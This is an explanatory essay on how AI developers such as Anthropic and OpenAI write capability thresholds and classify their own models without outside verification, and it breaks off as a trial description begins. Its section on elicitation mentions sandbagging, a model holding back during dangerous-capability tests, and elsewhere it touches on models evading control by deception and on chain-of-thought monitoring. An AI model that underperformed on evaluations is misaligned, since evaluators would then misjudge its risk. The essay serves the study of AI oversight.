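# How AI developers classify the dangerous capabilities of their own models without outside verification

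## What it means for a developer to classify its own model

The companies that build the most capable AI models also decide which of those models are dangerous. At least twelve of them have published a safety framework, a document in which the company describes the abilities that would call for stronger protection and what it will do when a model has them. Before releasing a model, the company's staff test it and compare the results with those descriptions to decide whether it has any of the abilities. Their decision affects how the company protects the model and whether the public gets it at all, but often nobody outside the company can check it.

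In the first half of 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had a model called Mythos that could discover previously unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human guidance. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that Mythos found thousands of such flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, at a cost that could fall below $50 a run. The work of producing such a list is the same whether a browser maker wants it for repairs or a criminal wants it for attacks. Somebody has to decide whether such a model is too dangerous for general release, and in this case Anthropic decided first. The US Commerce Department stepped in later, ordering the suspension of Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, within days of its public release in June.

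### Capability, use and risk

Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning an ability of an AI model that serves both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. The term has no standard definition. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a reporting system between AI developers and the US government, notes that some American regulations limit "dual-use" to items with both commercial and military applications, while other writers apply it to anything that can be used for good or harm. The broader meaning suits AI better, because developers worry about criminals and terrorists as well as armies.

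The nearest thing to an official definition was in the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the disclosure proposal found such definitions too vague. A company unsure what counts may report everything to avoid liability, or may withhold a report because it doubts that legal protections cover it.

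Capability is what a model can do, use is what somebody does with it, and risk is the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm. Mythos has the same capability on a browser maker's computers as on a thief's, but the risk is very different. Risk also depends on how many people have access, what safeguards restrict them, and how well the targets can defend themselves.

Anthropic (2023) tried to separate capability from safeguards in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model's level was meant to reflect its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not it had been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic did this because a model could be stolen, and it estimated that the thief could almost certainly remove the refusals with further training, for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

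Anthropic's definitions of the levels still took risk into account, though, because they measured danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. A model might therefore drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 without changing, because defences had improved or the dangerous information had become common. Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because it feared a race to the bottom if every developer could use that excuse.

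### Where safety frameworks came from

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became the separate organisation METR. In a statement for that autumn's UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic said it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Anthropic modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had yet built. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three policies and found the same basic design in each, with tests for dangerous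 abilities and stronger protection as a model approached a threshold.

Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do likewise. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies would set the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and would assess for themselves whether a model had crossed them. In the extreme case they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in these assessments. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with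 published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still relied on that count in July 2026. The same month, the Future of Life Institute reported no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu) had both agreed to the commitments in Seoul.

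### Four steps

Every classification of this kind involves a criterion, evidence, a judgement and a consequence, in that order. Anthropic's decision about Claude 2, which it announced in the 2023 policy, is a simple example.

The criterion is a general description that a model must fit to fall in a class. A criterion that marks a level of ability in a whole model is called a capability threshold. Anthropic wrote two criteria for ASL-3, and a model had to meet only one of them. The first was that access to the model would substantially increase the risk of somebody deliberately causing a catastrophe. The second was an early ability to replicate itself without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks. The first criterion had no such number and relied on the word "substantially".

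The evidence was a set of tests on a model similar to Claude 2. Anthropic had tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons and, with the Alignment Research Center, its ability to act autonomously. The results of such tests depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, so a weak effort produces a reassuring result even if the model has dangerous capabilities.

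Anthropic judged that Claude 2 could supply some information relevant to catastrophic misuse, sometimes information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the danger much. It placed the model in ASL-2 and thought other companies' models probably belonged there too.

This classification carried fairly light duties. Anthropic had to publish a model card, enforce rules on acceptable use, train the model to refuse harmful requests and guard against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 would have required far more. Anthropic would have needed security good enough to keep most criminal and terrorist groups from stealing the model, and before release, world-class experts would have had to try hard to get dangerous help from it and fail. Anthropic would also have had to stop training if the security was not ready.

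Later frameworks cover these steps unevenly. Of the twelve METR reviewed, nine set capability thresholds and seven committed to full elicitation. All twelve described protective measures for released models, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. METR's list of common elements has no separate entry for how a company uses test results to reach a decision. The closest entry is "accountability", meaning oversight by boards or outsiders, which all twelve include in some form.

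The judgement matters more because tests often give no clear answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Another company with the same results might have waited for firmer proof of danger before accepting the expense of those safeguards.

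### Whole models and single requests

Developers classify requests and users as well as models. A model's class determines which safeguards it needs, and many of those safeguards sort requests. A usage policy sets out what customers may ask a model to do, and an automated request filter blocks requests or answers that appear to break that policy.

Anthropic used both kinds of classification in 2023. It assigned Claude 2 to a level, and it ran a separate model over users' prompts and Claude's replies to detect harmful ones. For future ASL-3 models, it also raised the possibility of tiered access, which would give a small group of vetted users help that was too dangerous to offer everyone, such as biological knowledge useful for cancer research.

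The four steps also apply to user requests. If a user asks for a program that exploits a particular flaw, the usage policy supplies the criterion, and the evidence is the request together with whatever the company knows about the account. A filter or the model makes the judgement, and the consequence may be a refusal. But while staff can spend weeks testing a model before release, nobody can examine each later request that closely. The evidence is also weaker, since a security engineer and a thief may type the same words. A developer could therefore classify its model correctly and still misjudge many of its users.

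### What outsiders cannot check

When people call a classification "unverified", they may mean that outsiders cannot check the evidence, the judgement based on it, or whether the developer then did what it had promised. Outsiders may be able to check one of these but not the others.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test and rarely lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. A published table can show the same low score whether testers spent a month seriously trying to elicit a capability or only an afternoon.

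If the company published everything, readers might know how much better novices did at a laboratory task with the model than with a search engine, but still be unable to say whether the difference was "substantial", because that is a matter of judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that adopted all its peers' leading practices would have scored 54 per cent on the review's scale, three times the median.

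Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test signalled that a model was nearing ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and consider whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. This is reasonable, since Anthropic had deliberately set the tests to go off early, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had replaced a test because it was too cautious or because its result was inconvenient.

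*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Some of the relevant facts are awkward to publish, since a full description of how a company protects its models from theft would help thieves. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model neared a red line. Anyone checking compliance has to know which version of a policy applied at the time, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4.

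External verification here means that a body the developer does not control checks a classification and sees the evidence behind it. Disclosure does not meet this standard, because the developer chooses what goes into its system card, the published report on a model's tests and safeguards. External testing is useful but also falls short, because outside testers may discover an ability that the developer missed but not see the developer's own results or how it reached its decision. Brundage and colleagues add that developers who grant deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

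An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, involves more than verifying one classification. Auditors with access to confidential material would check the company's safety claims and examine its practices as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models. A compliance review checks only whether the company did what its framework required, so a company could pass with a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

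### Why leave the decision to the developer?

The best reason for a developer to classify its own model is that it has the expertise and the access. Good tests need more access than the public product gives. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that a model trained to refuse can appear harmless in a test while still having the dangerous ability, so testers have to get past the refusals, which may require training the model further. Some tests should take place during the original training, before outsiders have anything to examine. New abilities can also appear without anyone planning them. Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new model might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost or supersonic speed. The developer is the first in a position to notice such abilities.

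This is a strong argument for having developers run tests, but a weaker one for letting them make the final judgment on the results, because a company can sell its model sooner and with fewer restrictions if the model falls below the threshold. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They accept that many of the details should stay confidential, but they see no reason in principle why AI developers could not share sensitive material under controlled terms, as companies already do with financial auditors and potential buyers.

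## How capability thresholds are written

Developers normally write and apply their own capability thresholds. When the wording is loose, a company can use the same test results to argue that a model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't. Tighter wording lets outsiders predict the classification, but the company must settle the details before anyone has seen the models the threshold will cover.

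### Four kinds of rule

The easiest rule to apply is a list of named items. When the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, nobody needed to test a model to know whether the order covered it. Lists can also name pathogens, chemicals or tasks. But a list covers only what its writers thought of, and a developer could avoid a list of dangerous models by releasing a slightly different one under a new name. Somebody has to keep adding to the list, which is hard in an industry that replaces its products every few months.

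Another kind of rule uses a measured proxy, a quantity that tends to rise with danger. The best-known proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and lawmakers have chosen 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations as cut-offs. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it passes the lower cut-off and falls well short of the higher one. The developer can do this sum before training starts, and an auditor with the company's records can repeat it.

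Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, though, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. Developers can also distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, which passes on much of its ability with little compute. OpenAI therefore applies its framework to distilled models that show unexpectedly large gains, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

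A capability criterion describes what the model can do, such as helping a novice to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI has two levels of criteria, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its criteria Critical Capability Levels. Capability criteria track danger more closely than compute does, because they apply no matter how the developer obtained the ability. But someone has to design a test for the ability and then decide whether the results fit the description.

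An outcome criterion describes the harm itself. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses much lower figures, covering the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. OpenAI published the second framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, and it acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophe differently.

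Outcome criteria track danger by definition, and their meaning is stable, since fifty deaths will mean the same in ten years. But nobody can observe the outcome before release, so the developer has to forecast it and decide how much of an attack to attribute to the model and how much to the attacker. An outcome criterion by itself is therefore almost useless for classifying a new model.

| Kind of rule | How easily outsiders can check it | How closely it tracks danger | How it ages |
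|---|---|---|---|
| List of named items | Very easily | Well for listed items, not at all for others | Badly, unless somebody keeps updating it |
| Measured proxy | Fairly easily, with the company's records | Loosely | Badly, as methods improve |
| Capability criterion | With difficulty, because it needs tests and judgement | Closely, if the tests bring out the ability | Fairly well |
| Outcome criterion | Only after the harm | By definition | Well |

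OpenAI considers outcomes earlier, when it chooses which capabilities should have a threshold. A capability qualifies only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also be either immediate or irreversible, and must not have been possible on the same terms with the tools available around 2021. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these conditions, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research. The measurability requirement is understandable, but it leaves dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for without a threshold.

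### High and Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's current thresholds come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, issued in April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version seems to have appeared by the end of November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI was still using the existing labels on 5 November. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, that day and rated it Critical.

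This delay matters because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The company announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached Critical. In Version 2, OpenAI sets no standard for the safeguards that a Critical model needs and says only that it will halt further development until it has specified one.

OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. A model could do this by carrying out a whole operation automatically against "reasonably hardened targets", or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically. A bank with a full-time security team is presumably a reasonably hardened target and a village library is not, but most organisations fall somewhere between the two. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness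 Framework*, a commentary on version 2, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially this one, because cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. A model that OpenAI wrongly places below High in cybersecurity could therefore lack safeguards against both malicious users and its own misbehaviour.

Critical also has two criteria, and a model needs to meet only one. A model equipped with tools meets the first if it can, "without human intervention", find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model meets the second if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

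The word "many" has no number attached, and it is unclear what to count. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. All of these flaws are in one piece of software, which could count as one system, or as millions if each machine running Linux is counted separately.

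"Hardened" presumably means more here than "reasonably hardened" does in the High threshold, though OpenAI does not say how much more. It could mean software with every available update, or also require a security team watching for intruders. "Critical systems" might mean power stations and hospitals, or include a web browser that billions of people use. Taken literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that wrote only the most damaging exploits. OpenAI can hardly have intended that, and probably meant that the model must be able to exploit flaws up to the most severe.

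OpenAI's phrase "without human intervention" does not distinguish between kinds of human involvement. Somebody always chooses the target, sets up the computer and starts the model. A tester may also restart a crashed run or tell the model which of its leads looks promising. Pointing out a promising lead contributes some skill to the attack, but the other actions arguably do not.

OpenAI's plainer description in September did not settle the matter. *Path to Astra* describes a model that can break into many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which allows a person to guide some steps. It also leaves out the severity levels and the word "critical", and it assumes "the right tools and access", while the framework mentions only tools. Access could include the target's source code, which would make flaws easier to find. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)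 gave nearly the same description but referred to "new ways" of exploiting the flaws. OpenAI may have meant these passages only as summaries for the public. Still, somebody who read only the summaries would put more models in the Critical class than somebody applying the full text.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats both thresholds almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3 of a cyber scale, and adds examples such as long-running stealthy campaigns. OpenAI calls the tiers measurable thresholds and describes the scale as an attempt to quantify capabilities, but none of the three cyber tiers includes a number.

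### Two honest readings of one model

Suppose a company tests a model twice. In the first test, staff give it debugging tools and the latest versions of twenty products, including browsers, operating systems, network equipment and five industrial controllers. The model writes working exploits for unknown flaws in eight products, including two browsers and an operating system, but fails on all five controllers.

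A cautious reader would call this Critical, because the model succeeded on eight well-defended products, which counts as "many", and a great deal depends on browsers and operating systems. Someone reading the threshold literally would object that the model failed on most of the products, including every one that runs a factory or a power station.

In the second test, staff tell the model to steal a file from a simulated company network with working defences. It succeeds in six of ten attempts, but in four of those six it stalls partway and a tester types "continue". The cautious reader counts all six as successes because typing one word contributes no expertise, while the literal reader counts only the two in which no human intervened.

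These readers agree on every fact, and neither is trying to help or hurt the company. The company could have prevented the disagreement by deciding before the tests which products to include, how many exploits count as "many" and what a tester was allowed to type. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance for its automated tests, but it does not state them in the framework, and the final decision also reflects what it calls "holistic judgment".

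### Novices, experts and the tools of 2021

OpenAI's biological and chemical thresholds are more specific about who receives the help. A model is High if it gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known threat. The help must be meaningful compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

Anthropic's first policy compared models with search engines and textbooks, which improve over time. If a new model crossed the threshold only by being much more helpful than whatever was already public, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single step crossing it. Fixing the baseline at a date prevents this, but testing becomes more awkward as the years pass, because a fair comparison needs a group of novices working without AI, and ordinary search engines now include it.

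A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to "a novel CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC is the US public health agency, and Class A is its short list of the most serious agents, including smallpox and anthrax. A novel agent cannot be on that list, so somebody still has to judge whether it is comparable. A model can also reach Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and reserves the higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons.

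The most precise wording in OpenAI's framework is in a third category, AI self-improvement. A model is Critical if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. Outsiders with access to the company's records could check this fairly easily, but only after several months of the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to give warning of. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and offers a leading one as an alternative, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". This could give an earlier warning, but it would be much easier to dispute whether a model had met it.

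### What companies have put in writing

OpenAI's wording is fairly typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed twelve frameworks and found their commitments too vague to predict decisions from. For the review, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each company on each criterion. They published a reason, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

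Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54 per cent. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience compared with aviation. Their study predates the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

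The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the best was 75 per cent. It was narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, the part of a framework where thresholds belong, at 17 and 39 per cent. A company that wants better thresholds will find much less to copy from competitors than one that wants clearer lines of responsibility.

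In the researchers' ideal framework, a company would start from a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It would then set pairs of measurable conditions, so that if a model reached a certain score, its safeguards would have to meet a certain standard. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. OpenAI, for example, promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

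Outsiders can check very little against such wording. Most of the companies also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about drastic steps such as pausing development, so a company could consider a pause, decide against it and still keep its word. The researchers concluded that current frameworks are better suited to improving a company's own practice than to holding it to account. They also warned that, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework includes a change log.

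### Precision or durability

Developers could write thresholds as numbers. If a company set its threshold at ten zero-day exploits in a specified set of twenty products, outsiders could predict its decision and would notice if it later raised the figure to fifteen.

Precise thresholds also have problems. Once a company knows the twenty products, it can train the model to avoid those products specifically, or delay fixing whatever makes it fail on them. Even without bad intent, the set becomes outdated as the products change and testers find better ways of using models. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later tools may reveal more capabilities. A figure that seemed cautious in 2025 could be far too lax by 2027, and the company would still be complying with its own policy.

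Vague criteria are less likely to become outdated. A threshold that refers to "many hardened systems" will probably still describe something dangerous in five years, whatever software people are using. But the company decides what the phrase means each time it applies the threshold, usually when a finished model is waiting for release.

It is probably better for a company to keep the general criterion for a long time and attach a precise test to it. The company would replace the test on a schedule, and would publish it or give it to an outsider before each new model is ready. It could then update the test without moving the threshold, and could not choose how to interpret the criterion after seeing the results. Someone would still have to judge whether the new test was as demanding as the old one, but they could do so before knowing which answer would suit the company.

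### Perplexity as a threshold

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a much more measurable kind of threshold for the whole industry. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They argue that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which would be based on perplexity alongside other evaluations.

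Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that really did come next, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), had made the case for this measure eight days earlier and published the company's own figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects more such abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically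 gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47 per cent.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they can monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The November proposal does not give a figure for the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

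A perplexity score depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so it is harder to check than it looks. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, and no figures from other laboratories are available, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that companies are hard to compare because different tokens and training data produce different scores. If the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 90, a company that divides the passage into 100 tokens reports 0.90, while one that divides it into 90 tokens reports 1.00. The predictions are equally good, but the scores are further apart than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead,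 but they would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and probably an outsider to keep it secret.

Perplexity is less closely linked to danger than Pachocki's examples suggest. It reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and largely misses post-training, which teaches the model to reason and carry out tasks. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity threshold would have treated the two models as roughly equal. Perplexity is also a poor guide to which abilities a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

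A fixed limit on perplexity would not hold capability constant either. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined open-weight reasoning models using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller still, because companies that met the cap would have an incentive to put more effort into post-training.

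Perplexity is still more informative than training compute because it reflects efficiency improvements that a count of operations misses, and thezvi supports it as one measure among several. It would work best as a signal that developers should examine a model closely for particular dangers. OpenAI expects its limits to change as safeguards and human abilities improve, which suggests that it mainly means to allow more capable models over time. Ivanov's result implies that a perplexity limit would also need regular tightening just to keep marking the same level of capability.

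## From test results to a classification

Nobody can safely test most of what the thresholds describe. OpenAI cannot ask a novice to make a biological weapon with its model's help. Its staff instead test abilities that are safer to measure and infer the rest, so the classification can only be as reliable as that inference.

### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's biology tests are a good example because the company has published its procedure in some detail. It starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, how they would do it and where an AI model could help them. The *Preparedness Framework* divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews and approves each threat model.

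Staff then write or adopt proxy tests, which measure something related to the danger. For biology, these include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, where a novice is likely to get stuck. The tests are automated, and OpenAI sets a performance level for each one in advance, which it calls an "indicative threshold".

The scores mean little without good elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full capabilities. OpenAI's testers are supposed to use the model's most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps). If the company plans to release the model's weights, the testers should also try training it further, because attackers could do the same. A model might still hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI suggests either finding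 an elicitation method that overcomes this or assuming a cautiously high estimate of the model's real capabilities.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive work such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model, running a laboratory study or bringing in outside evaluators. If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group can clear the model based on those tests alone.

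The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and picks its chair. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which could make it harder for managers to quietly ignore an awkward finding.

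Under the Anthropic policy in force in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, plans for responding to a worrying result went to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. Neither arrangement gave anyone outside the company a vote.

OpenAI's arrangements may have changed since its 2025 framework, under which the report on every covered model goes to the Safety Advisory Group. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The new phrase could be loose wording in a blog post, or it could mean that the review is now optional. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported the disbanding of the preparedness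 team, which prepares the evidence, in July 2026, but that OpenAI maintains the team still exists.

### Why failure is better evidence than success

To make a virus in a laboratory, a novice has to keep cells alive, assemble DNA correctly and complete several other difficult steps. A model that gives bad advice about keeping cells alive probably can't guide a novice through the whole process, but one that gives good advice about it might still fail at the DNA. Proxy tests of necessary skills can therefore help rule out the whole capability, but they seldom prove that a model has reached a threshold.

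In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this approach a bottleneck assessment and describes two other methods, one that takes fewer resources and one that takes more. The first is to compare the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the company can infer that it is safe too. The second is to simulate a large part of the attack, for example by having novices attempt a harmless version of the work with and without the model. Roughly, a company would use comparison for models well behind the best, look for bottlenecks when comparison doesn't settle the matter, and simulate the attack when it can find no remaining bottleneck. The Forum acknowledges that real assessments are often less orderly.

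Each kind of rule-out can fail. A comparison repeats any mistake made in classifying the older model, and broad benchmarks can miss an improvement in one narrow but dangerous field. A bottleneck assessment relies on experts to identify the right bottleneck, and they might decide that a novice's poor manual skills are the main obstacle when a real attacker could hire a technician. Even a simulation can mislead if the novices use the model badly.

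Ruling out a dangerous capability also becomes harder as models improve. Once a model passes every test of a skill that the capability requires, the company can no longer use those tests as evidence of safety, though the results don't prove that the model is dangerous. The company can write harder tests, but these take time, and the next model may pass them too.

### An invented example

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Its tests detect the capability 70 per cent of the time when it is present, and give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it is absent. A clean result should then lower the company's estimate from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

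Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and the tests miss 90 of them. The other 700 lack it, and the tests correctly clear 630. That makes 720 clean results, of which 90 are wrong:

P(capable | clean) = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5%

The clean result has cut the risk by more than half, but one in eight of the cleared models is dangerous.

Now suppose the testers are in a hurry and put less effort into elicitation, so they detect the capability only 40 per cent of the time. They miss 180 of the 300 dangerous models, and a clean result now leaves a 22 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. The company can truthfully publish the same sentence in both cases, for example "our tests did not indicate that the model had reached the threshold".

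The company could instead make its tests more sensitive by lowering the score that sets off an alarm. The tests might then detect 95 per cent of dangerous models but give false alarms for 40 per cent of harmless ones. A clean result would be much more reassuring, but only about half of the alarms would be for dangerous models.

| Invented test | Detects the capability | False alarms | Chance of capability after a clean result | Chance of capability after an alarm |
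|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Weak elicitation | 40% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| Lower alarm score | 95% | 40% | 3.4% | 50% |

Anthropic made roughly the last of these choices in 2023, when it deliberately set its tests to trigger early. This makes sense for a company that wants to rule out dangerous capabilities reliably, as long as it has a plan for handling the many false alarms.

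Running more tests helps less when the tests are not independent. If the company ran a second, independent test with the same figures as the strong one, two clean results would leave a chance of only 4.5 per cent. But tests of the same model usually share testers, scaffold and settings. If the model held back in the first test, or the testers never found the right way to prompt it, the same thing will probably happen in the second.

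In practice, nobody knows the detection rate. To measure it directly, a company would need a set of models it already knew to be dangerous. It could get a rough estimate by training a model to hide a skill it is known to have, then checking whether a separate group of testers can get the model to show it. The starting figure of 30 per cent is also a guess, and two experts might reasonably differ on it by a factor of three.

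### What happened in a real laboratory

A threat simulation shows how hard it is to measure uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial they ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

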